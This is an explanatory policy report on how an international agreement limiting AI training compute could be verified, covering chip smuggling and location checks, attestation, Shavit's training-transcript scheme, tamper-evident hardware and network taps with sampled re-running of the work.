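Nobody knows how many Nvidia chips have been smuggled into China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), but he gave no total. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips, which would be about a million H100s or a smaller number of newer chips that each use more power. These estimates cover different periods and depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. Even the lower estimate would be enough for more than fifty clusters of 8,000 chips.

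Most of those chips are probably doing ordinary work for Chinese companies. China could declare them under an agreement, but it would be admitting how it got them, and the United States would learn where its controls had failed. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for existing chips, or both governments would have a reason to leave them off the list.

Smuggling is only part of the gap, because Chinese companies also use chips remotely in other countries. An inventory of China and the United States alone would miss many of them. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. A US rule of November 2026 bars Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips that they are not allowed to buy, but front companies make it hard to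 enforce, as they do with the rules on sales.

Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace three likely routes into China, through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia and the corporate owners of a $4.6 billion importer. An outsider can therefore learn a good deal without spies. But these were commercial deals that left records, and a government building a secret cluster for its own use could hide much of the paperwork.

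China's own factories are a further problem because a state that wants to hide chips may also control the records of how many were made there. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Even then, for every million H100s' worth of compute Nvidia produces, Huawei would add 40,000, enough for five hidden clusters of the size calculated above. The verifier would need access to the Chinese factories, and China would presumably ask for the same access to TSMC's.

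### Finding a chip by the speed of light

The United States has tried several ways to track chips after they are sold. According to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments. A tracker in a crate may help convict a smuggler, but it stops being useful once someone takes the chips out, and secret trackers would be poorly suited to an agreement between rivals.

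A better method is to time a signal to the chip and back. A computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of delay. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in air, which raises the limit to 750 kilometres. Either figure rules out China, since even Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore.

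The owner can delay the answer but can't make it arrive faster than light, so the timing rules out places that are too far away, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Delay makes the chip look further away and widens the area where it could be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that a suspiciously large area would itself be a warning. Satellite navigation is much more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged the timing method precise enough for export controls and relatively cheap, because it needs only software. According to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

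The key is the weak point because someone with physical access to a chip might extract it, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A small computer in Malaysia could then answer location checks in place of a thousand chips in China. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. Nobody has shown that this works on hundreds of thousands of chips, or against an opponent who has studied those differences.

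The most thorough assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It concludes that a timing system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also warns of significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Of the methods it compared, only timing checks and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough to consider. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. CSET still recommends using inspectors to follow up the leads. It also recommends having a certified third party run the servers so that chipmakers don't have to police their own customers.

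The report's endorsement is qualified and serves a modest purpose. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote it, told Tavenner that enforcement can't stop all smuggling and should aim to disrupt the large rings. An agreement to limit training would need more than that, because a single missed cluster could be enough to break it. It would also have to distinguish between sites in the same country. Knowing that a chip is within 500 kilometres of Singapore helps keep it out of China, but a Chinese chip within 500 kilometres of Shanghai could be in a declared data centre or a secret one. A landmark server inside the declared building would narrow down the chip's location much further, if the owner allowed it and the inspectors could trust it.

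### The Chip Security Act and its critics

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would make exporters of advanced AI chips use a security mechanism that shows whether the chips have gone somewhere forbidden. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists as options periodic site visits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, timing checks, or another method the government approves. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that gives the government a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that by July the bill was on its way into the Senate's annual defence bill, along with two others on chip exports. On 5 December the Council on Foreign Relations expected Congress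 to pass all three by the end of the year.

The bill leaves many details to the officials who will apply it. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" site visits. An owner who knows the date of a visit can move incriminating chips before the inspectors arrive. The 2001 draft bioweapons protocol had the same fault, because it gave sites two weeks' notice of visits.

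The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. On 1 December, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that the company would require a group of cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of chips for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

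The security objection has more force. Nvidia says it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location features would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill does not require a kill switch or anything else that hinders a chip from working. That addresses deliberate sabotage by the American government, but not mistakes in the new software. A Chinese buyer might not trust the assurance anyway, because the American government could change the bill's terms. Two countries that wanted to check each other would need software that both had examined.

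### The people who would know

Some of the people who build a secret cluster may reveal it. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. One layer uses security features built into the chips, and two use separate devices that record network traffic or physical signs such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. The human layers need much less preparation and can, in principle, find a site that no device monitors.

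A whistleblower programme would give staff a safe and private way to report a violation, and possibly a reward. Baker and colleagues want it to be narrow, so that an engineer could report an undeclared cluster without handing over the code that runs on it. How well it works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one will report it that year is 87% if 200 people know, but 18% if only 20 do.

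These figures overstate how well the method works, because a state can choose people for their loyalty and threaten their families. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. By then the programme had been breaking the treaty for well over a decade. An AI company whose engineers change jobs often and talk to friends at rival firms would probably find it harder to keep such a secret, though a military computing centre might not.

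In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report chip smuggling. Senator Mike Rounds, one of its sponsors, said the rewards would go to whistleblowers who bring credible information (New Kerala, 2026). The House has not yet voted on it. Such a law may work well against smugglers who are in business for the money, but it would be less attractive to a Chinese official who could never safely spend the reward.

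Interviews can draw information from people who have not come forward. Inspectors can question an electrician, a purchasing clerk and a researcher separately and check whether their accounts conflict. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing inspectors alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, which it says would make an unapproved training run very hard to miss. This is plausible at a declared site, but inspectors would not know whom to interview about a hidden one. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

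Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the other side's consent by recruiting agents, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. However, a government that finds something this way may be unable to show its evidence to anyone else, as happened in disputes over biological weapons. The three human layers are also not fully independent, because a state that confines the work to a few dozen loyal people weakens all of them at once.

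### What shows from outside

Baker and colleagues consider satellite images useful but not sufficient on their own. Large data centres are conspicuous because they take many months to build and have rows of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. An analyst can estimate a site's power from the number and size of its coolers. But images don't show the chips inside, and a cluster of 8,000 H100s is tiny compared with a modern AI campus. It could fit inside an existing warehouse or factory, or underground.

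Power records can narrow the search for hidden chips. A warehouse that suddenly draws 11 megawatts around the clock needs an explanation, but an aluminium smelter that already uses several hundred megawatts could add that much without attracting notice. Splitting the cluster across sixteen sites would reduce the load at each to about 0.7 megawatts, which is normal for a hospital or a large office building, although the slow connections between sites would make training harder. The records may also be unreliable if the state owns the electricity company that keeps them. If the state uses its own generators, there will be no electricity bill, but the generators will still need fuel deliveries and produce waste heat, which infrared satellites may detect.

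Chips in storage use no power, so monitoring electricity use won't reveal them. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. If installed together, they could in principle complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about five days. An inventory therefore has to include warehouses as well as data centres.

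### What an inventory gives away

A full list of a company's chips shows how much computing power it has, where the chips are, who supplied them and how fast its capacity is growing, though it contains no code, weights or customer data. A competitor would learn the most from orders and deliveries, which show next year's capacity before it is switched on, while an army would be most interested in the addresses.

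The owner doesn't have to publish this list for inspectors to check it. Each line could hold a chip's serial number, its site and the date it arrived. The owner adds a long random number to each line, then turns the line into a hash commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the contents without revealing them. The verifier receives only the fingerprints. Without the random numbers, a rival could guess serial numbers and addresses until the fingerprints matched. The inspectors then choose 750 fingerprints at random, and the owner reveals those lines and shows the chips. The owner can't change the other lines afterwards without altering their fingerprints. Cryptographic methods can also compare two private lists and reveal only the entries that don't match, which could be used to check the manufacturers' sales against the owners' inventories.

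This protects suppliers, delivery dates and most of the details of expansion. It doesn't protect the total, since the verifier can count the fingerprints, and it protects locations only for a while. If a country kept two million chips at 40 sites of similar size, a sample of 750 would include about 19 from each, so a single round would reveal every address. Bringing the chosen chips to a neutral building would hide the addresses, but a chip from a secret cluster would pass that test as easily as one from a declared data centre. The inspectors will therefore have to know the addresses, though an agreement can keep them from competitors and the public.

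## Having the chip report on its own work

Inspectors can't see what AI chips are computing, but recent chips can produce signed statements about the software they run. Chipmakers developed this feature, called attestation, so that a company renting a machine in someone else's data centre could check it remotely. A treaty verifier would be in much the same position, except that the machine's owner might be a government that wanted to cheat.

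### How attestation works

Nvidia publishes few details of its system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from patents, the open parts of the software and messages they intercepted on a machine with H100 chips. It works roughly as follows:

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret key into the chip's fuses. The key is permanent and different for every chip. Nvidia also signs a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
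2. When the chip starts, a small unchangeable program checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of software before running it, and the checks continue from piece to piece. The chip also takes a fingerprint (a hash) of what it loads. It combines these measurements with its secret key to make another key, which it uses to sign reports.
3. The verifier requests a report and sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report that includes this number, to show that it isn't an old recording, and 64 records with fingerprints of components such as firmware (built-in software) and settings.
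4. The verifier checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends with Nvidia's own, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has withdrawn any of them.
5. The verifier downloads Nvidia's list of correct fingerprints and compares them with the report. If any differ, the chip fails.

An ordinary processor loads the programs that an AI chip runs, so the verifier also needs a report from that processor, backed by its maker, such as Intel or AMD. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the two chips form a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that hides the weights and customers' questions even from the people who run the data centre. The chips encrypt everything that passes between them, and the AI chip releases the keys only after the checks succeed.

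The same hardware could therefore both give a verifier evidence and protect the developer's secrets. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that Apple, Google and WhatsApp have designed AI services around TEEs so that users can check that the company can't read their messages. An agreement could build on this commercial work.

The protection slows some work down. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98% of normal speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that calculations inside Nvidia's B300 chip lost only 0.2%, but serving a language model to users lost 13 to 27%, because data moves slowly into and out of the protected area. Changing one software setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test. Most of these figures come from single runs, but a loss of a fifth would be expensive for a company with a million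 chips. Developers would probably want better software before accepting the protection everywhere.

### What the reports leave out

| What the verifier wants to know | What current attestation shows |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia chip? | Yes, if Nvidia has kept its keys safe |
| Which software did the machine load? | Yes, as it was at start-up |
| Where is the chip? | Nothing; this needs a separate location check |
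| Which chips are working together? | Only in part, and only within small groups |
| What is the computation for? | Nothing |
| How much computing has the company done in total? | Nothing |

A training program has the same fingerprint whether it trains a model on French or virology. Nvidia warns customers that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself". Gloria Z suggests building the rule into the software. An approved program would record the computing resources each job used and add a summary to a log that nobody could alter unnoticed. The chips would attest that they were running this program. The verifier could then read the summaries without seeing any customer's data.

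Someone would still have to read the program's source code and confirm that the running version came from it. Training code may contain the methods that the developer most wants to hide, and Gloria Z leaves open whether auditors could judge it with the secret parts removed. The security firm Trail of Bits, which audited WhatsApp's system, stressed that a program can also have the correct fingerprint and still behave differently because of a setting that the fingerprint doesn't cover.

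The missing total is harder to deal with. The owner of a machine can start another protected area next to the one that the verifier has checked, and neither has any information about the other. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, that keeps 1% of its capacity for undeclared work:

10,000 × 1% × 10^15 = 10^17 FLOP a second.

That is enough to reach 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in 116 days. Gloria Z thinks power measurements, surprise tests and repeated calculations might together narrow this gap, but says nobody has a settled design.

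A cap on single training runs also requires the verifier to know which chips worked together. On the B300 servers that Yin and Wang tested, users could verify each chip, but not the software controlling the switches between chips or the routes those switches used. Nvidia says its newer Vera Rubin system puts 72 AI chips, their processors and the links between them into one security domain, but a run on 100,000 chips would need nearly 1,400 of these systems. At the CC Summit, a confidential computing conference, in June 2026, Nvidia presented a method for extending the protection across several machines, but said that attesting dozens of chips as one system was a challenge.

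### Shavit's scheme for checking training

Attestation identifies the software, but a verifier also needs evidence of what the chips did with it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed getting this from the weights, and much of the later work on verifying training through chips starts from this scheme. (Chinchilla is a language model.)

Developers spread a large model over many chips, so each chip holds a piece of the weights in its memory. Under Shavit's scheme, firmware would pause each chip at random, about once every ten days, and copy its piece of the weights into the owner's storage. The chip would keep only a fingerprint of the copy. The owner couldn't swap in harmless weights beforehand, because nobody would know when the next copy was due. The verifier could later demand the copy that matched the fingerprint.

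The developer would also keep a training transcript, made up of the settings, the training data in the order of use, and full copies of the weights at intervals. The verifier would receive only fingerprints of the transcript. If inspectors found a fingerprint of some weights on a chip they had chosen, the developer would have to provide the transcript of the training that produced them. Both sides would check it on a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that they both trusted and had disconnected from the outside world. They would repeat a few short stretches of the training and see whether the weights came out nearly the same, since tiny hardware differences prevent an exact match. The cluster could then test the transcript against the rule and report only the result.

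A chip's reports on its own work could in principle verify compliance with a cap on compute, a ban on certain data or methods, or a requirement that models pass a test, without showing the verifier the data or the weights.

The scheme would need surprisingly few inspections. Take a country with two million declared chips and a cap of 10^26 FLOP. A developer passes the cap and continues to twice that amount, doing the second half in 30 days on about 97,000 H100s, or 4.8% of the country's chips. Only copies from the second half are incriminating, because a run that stopped at the cap would have been legal. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, the chance that it saves at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. A randomly chosen chip would therefore expose the run with a probability of 4.8% × 95% ≈ 4.6%, and 49 inspections would expose it with a probability of

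1 − (1 − 0.046)^49 ≈ 90%.

The developer would gain little by spreading the second half over a year. Only 7,900 chips would take part, but the inspectors could examine 49 chips every month, so by the end of the year they would have about the same chance of finding one of them. Shavit estimated that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere among ten million chips would take 232,000 inspections a year. This would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employs.

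These probabilities assume that inspectors can recognise a false transcript. A cheating developer might claim that the copied weights are just the random numbers that a training run starts with. Shavit would prevent this by requiring developers to generate those numbers with a known formula. Another safeguard would be to make developers commit to their training data before they know which weights the chips will copy. But this doesn't suit reinforcement learning, because the rollouts are generated during training. This gap was minor in 2023 but is serious now that rollouts can take so much of the compute.

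Researchers had already fooled earlier methods of proving how someone trained a model, and Shavit leaves open the problem of reliably detecting false transcripts. The verifier could keep some of its tests secret, which should deter what Shavit calls a covert adversary, a party willing to cheat only if it expects not to be caught.

The scheme also covers only chips that run the special firmware. Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and expected that an agreement would have to exempt some chips at first.

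Commercial demand has since produced part of what Shavit wanted. Nvidia's data-centre chips have had built-in keys, signed firmware and attestation since the H100. The parts that only a treaty would need have made less progress. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by readiness and places training transcripts among the plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that the central limitation of confidential computing was its restriction to single AI chips. That judgement soon became outdated when Yin and Wang ran protected work on two linked B300s.

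### Chips designed for verification

Other researchers want to build the checks into new hardware. Ansari compares three designs for counting a chip's operations:

| Design | How it would work | Cost and readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing counters | The H100 already counts its operations and data transfers, and new firmware would report the figures | The cheapest, since the circuits exist | Nvidia built the counters for finding faults, and owners can reach them through the firmware |
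| Small security blocks | Thousands of tiny circuits across the chip each stop part of it when its licence runs out | 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors; needs a new chip | The blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no sealed case around them |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) | A separate processor in a sealed case monitors every instruction and all data going to and from the AI chip | Strong physical security could take several years; nobody has published the effect on speed | Everything depends on one processor and its case |

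FlexHEG is the most ambitious of these. Its guarantee processor would count operations without double-counting, record fingerprints of the training data, and certify which techniques the developer had used. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. Ansari quotes its designers as "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", though they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules.

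*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop that considered a wider range of uses. Chips could encrypt the links between them, which would let a verifier confirm how many were connected and, if the agreement required it, limit that number. This would be stronger than the limits on cables, because a cheat could not get around it by adding a faster cable.

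The workshop also discussed offline licensing, under which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. In one version, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its normal speed. Intel has sold processor features in a similar way. A licence could require signatures from several governments, so that none of them could authorise a large training run alone. Ansari rates this shared control as speculative. It would also go well beyond verification, because a state that accepted it would let other governments switch off its computers.

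The delay may matter more than the cost. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get enough of the chips into use. If work started in January 2027, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari warns that chip production may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to get the mechanism into every chip. An agreement that had to start sooner would have to use the attestation in today's chips or separate equipment.

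### When the prover owns the machine

Chipmakers designed confidential computing mainly to stop software attacks by a dishonest administrator or another customer. A treaty verifier has to worry about the machine's owner, who keeps it in a private building for years. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections that Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell (Georgia Tech, *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*). AMD (2025) responded that physical attacks were outside the scope of its product and that it did not plan a fix. That may be acceptable for a guarded commercial data centre, but in an agreement between rival states the owner always has physical access, so a signed report from today's chips can't be enough by itself.

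Shavit had expected this and did not rely on the chips resisting attack. Most attacks on hardware damage it in ways that are very hard to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has special packaging. Ansari likewise argues that verifiers should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, because no hardware will keep out a determined state. Nuclear inspectors apply the same principle when they put a seal on a container, since the seal doesn't stop anyone from opening it but does show if someone has.

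The numbers favour this approach. A key stolen from one chip can forge reports only for that chip, provided the verifier has a list matching keys to serial numbers. A cheat who wanted false reports from 8,000 chips would have to tamper with thousands of machines, and the inspectors would need to find only one. If those 8,000 were among two million declared chips, and inspectors recognised tampering only half the time, 1,500 random inspections would still find at least one case with a probability of

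1 − (1 − 0.4% × 50%)^1,500 ≈ 95%.

Nobody has shown that inspectors would detect even half of a state's attempts at tampering. They would have to examine the whole server, because someone could tamper with the parts around a chip and leave the chip itself intact. Most existing machines have no tamper-evident seals and have been in their owners' hands for years. Honest repairs could also cause false alarms, since technicians routinely open servers. With a FlexHEG, a careless repair could destroy an expensive chip.

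Physical inspections also bring back some of the problems that attestation was supposed to avoid. Shavit suggests removing a server's storage and taking the rest to a neutral site, so that foreign inspectors don't have to enter the data centre. That protects most of the data, but the owner can't use the machine while it's away and may worry about what the inspectors did to it.

### Trusting the other side's chipmaker

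On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China (Fortune, 2025). The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely (TRT World, 2025).

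Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* then argued against adding any, noting that medical scanners and air-traffic systems also use the company's chips.

Outsiders can't fully check this denial because much of the firmware is secret. Gu and colleagues had to infer what some parts of the H100 do, and Nvidia's descriptions are inconsistent about which part carries out attestation. Kahan (2026), in ynet's *What Isn't Nvidia Telling?*, contrasts Nvidia's public position with the congressman's account of its private remarks. That account makes China's suspicion about tracking look more reasonable, but being able to locate a chip is very different from being able to switch it off.

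A remote off-switch is only one of China's possible worries. Attestation depends on the maker's keys, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) names trust in those keys as a condition of Nvidia's system. Gloria Z explains that anyone who controls them can in principle produce a valid report about any software without even having the chip. The maker also writes the firmware and publishes the list of correct fingerprints. Shavit worried that a chipmaker and a prover might secretly agree on firmware that switched off the logging. Which side has to worry depends on who made the chips and where they are:

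| Chips to be checked | Verifier | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in the United States | China | Washington could make Nvidia sign false reports for American developers |
| Nvidia chips in China | United States | China could tamper with the machines; China, for its part, might fear spying or a shutdown |
| Huawei chips in China | United States | Beijing could make Huawei sign false reports for Chinese developers |

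China would have to trust Nvidia in two of these cases, and the United States would have to trust Huawei in the other. Neither seems likely to agree to that. A government might be able to exploit the weakness by corrupting only a few engineers with access to the signing keys.

Publishing the design of the security circuits would help. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for the part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its software. Shavit noted in 2023 that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to use Caliptra. Chinese engineers could study such a design for backdoors, and American engineers could do the same if Huawei adopted it. But they would also need to know that the factory had followed the published design. Warhead inspectors have the same problem with their measuring devices, but an AI chip is far more complicated.

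The keys are a separate problem, because an open design doesn't reveal who has copies of them. Reports could require signatures from several parties, so that no one company could forge a report. Chips could also derive their keys from tiny accidental differences in their circuits, so the maker would not have to create and install them. Gloria Z considers the makers' control of the keys the biggest open question about using TEEs for this purpose.

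### How much of the 2001 problem remains

Attestation is most useful where evidence could disappear before an inspection. A vaccine plant can clean its tanks before inspectors arrive, but a developer can't remove a fingerprint that a chip saved during training without tampering with the chip. Saving fingerprints at random times would also make it hard for the developer to stage harmless activity in advance.

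It also protects most commercial secrets, because developers could keep their weights, data and customer records private and give the verifier only fingerprints and results. The main exception is the source code that someone has to review before the fingerprints mean anything.

The chip's reports make it easier to tell permitted work from forbidden work, because the verifier can at least learn which program a chip has loaded. But they don't show what the work is for, so a rule that depends on purpose would be almost as hard to check as the bioweapons ban. Transcripts could solve much of this problem if researchers found a reliable way to recognise false ones.

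When the concern is state secrets or false confidence, attestation mostly replaces trust in the prover with trust in the chip's manufacturer. A military data centre that uses a rival's chips has to trust the maker not to have built in a way to spy on it or shut it down, and a verifier has to trust the maker not to have signed false reports. The 2001 negotiators could choose inspectors from neutral countries, but no neutral country makes the leading AI chips. Taiwan, which has factories that make them, is claimed by China and armed by the United States.

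## Recording data-centre traffic and re-running samples of the work

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, thinks the field should mostly give up on building an AI chip that two rival states could both trust. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, he notes that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no circuits and would probably be undetectable even with an electron microscope. Weapons scientists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya's system therefore doesn't rely on trusted AI chips and puts the checks on the cables around them.

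Hidden computing is of little use to its owner if the results can't leave the servers. If a recording device sits on every cable leading out of a group of servers, verifiers can make the owner explain any data that left. A good explanation is a program and an input that reproduce that data exactly when rerun.

### What the taps record

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without altering it. Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp trading traffic at its exchange in Frankfurt, and about 100 American telecoms providers have probes for lawful wiretaps. The simplest way to copy the light in an optical fibre is to fuse two glass strands, so that some of the light goes down each. This kind of splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can check it under a microscope.

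A second device turns the copied traffic into hash commitments, like those that could protect an inventory of chips. Cankaya wants this device to do one fixed job and run no software that an attacker could change. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover keeps the traffic. If the prover later alters or deletes any of it, the remaining data will no longer match the hashes.

When chips are serving customers, the taps could surround a pod of a few hundred of them. The chips exchange huge volumes of numbers inside the pod, while the cables that cross its boundary mostly carry questions, answers, files and administrators' commands. The design depends on data having no other way out, so guards and cameras would watch who enters the data centre and what they touch, and sensors would monitor for suspicious radio or sound signals.

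### One request, from question to audit

Suppose a customer asks an AI model to summarise a contract.

1. The question enters the pod. The tap copies it as part of a stream that also contains other customers' questions, staff logins and file transfers.
2. The hashing device makes a hash of each small group of packets, the units in which networks send data. It can't tell where the customer's question begins or ends.
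3. The model writes its summary, which leaves over the same cable and past the same tap.
4. Both parties receive the hashes. The prover recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the device is sending nothing else. The device doesn't report the time, because it could hide a message in the last digits of a clock reading, so each party notes when the hashes arrive.
5. The prover stores the traffic and writes an entry in a manifest, its own record of what the machines were doing. The entry says which hashes cover the question and the summary, which model was running, and what settings a repeat would need.
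6. Perhaps months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the prover to account for them. The customer's summary is among them.
7. The prover feeds the stored traffic into an auditing environment inside its own data centre. This consists of three small clusters with no connection to the outside except a few guarded links. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
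8. Each cluster hashes the data again and compares the result with the original hashes. It then reassembles the question, runs it through the declared model and compares the new summary with the recorded one.
9. Each cluster applies the agreement's rules, for example by checking that the model is on an approved list.
10. The clusters compare their verdicts. If all three agree that nothing is wrong, the verifier learns that these hashes passed.

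If the prover can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the challenge. If the data match but re-running the work gives a different summary, the prover may have lied about the model or its settings, or there may have been a technical fault. If the clusters produce different results, they release no verdict and the parties investigate.

Re-running the work requires fast AI chips, which the verifier may not trust either. Cankaya would put a small, simple computer in charge of them. It would give the chips the input but not the recorded summary, so a sabotaged chip couldn't fake a match by copying the summary.

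Suppose the pod was secretly taking part in a large training run. It would have to send gradients to other pods, which would combine them with their own. The tap would hash these gradients like any other traffic. If the verifier picked those hashes, the prover would have to find an approved model and a plausible question that together produced exactly the same bytes, and would almost certainly fail.

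Using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud, would be harder to detect. The re-run would match the record, so software in the auditing environment would have to read the text and judge whether the use was forbidden. Cankaya expects AI inspectors to do this, and they will sometimes be wrong. But the prover keeps the records, so the verifier can check them again when better software is available, and a cheat would have to fool that software too.

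### The odds of catching a cheat

The auditing environment can repeat only a tiny share of a data centre's work, so the scheme depends on random sampling. If the prover hides *k* pieces of forbidden work and the verifier samples each piece with probability *s*, the chance that it samples at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If the verifier samples 0.1% of all work and the prover has hidden 5,000 pieces, each piece has a 99.9% chance of not being sampled. The chance that none of them is sampled is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%, so the verifier has about a 99.3% chance of sampling at least one.

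When *s* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *s* × *k*, the number of hits the verifier can expect, which is five in this example. Sampling one piece in a million would work equally well against five million hidden pieces.

AI work usually comes in a very large number of pieces. Suppose a developer disguises 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement-learning rollouts as customer traffic. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a rollout of 100,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP. The developer would have to hide about five billion rollouts, and a verifier who sampled one piece in a billion could still expect to sample about five of the hidden rollouts.

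The verifier can also check a fixed number of records instead of a fixed share. If a prover has falsified 0.1% of its records, checking 3,000 at random gives a 95% chance of catching it, whether there are a million records or a trillion. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, estimates that repeating 3,200 typical requests to a model of this size would take about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 could do that in under three hours, on the assumptions used earlier for the cap. The same work takes about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models.

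These odds depend on several assumptions. The prover must commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick. The forbidden work must leave a record, and re-running the work must expose it. If re-running misses half the false records, the 99.3% chance of detection in the first example falls to 92%. The hidden work must also be split into many pieces. A prover that packed it into ten very large pieces would have only a 1% chance of being caught at a sampling rate of 0.1%, so an agreement would have to limit how much computing can count as one piece.

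### A cheat who fears being caught

Sampling works best against a covert adversary, the kind of cheat that Shavit also had in mind. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell developed this model, and Cankaya applies it to states. Such a party won't cheat if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

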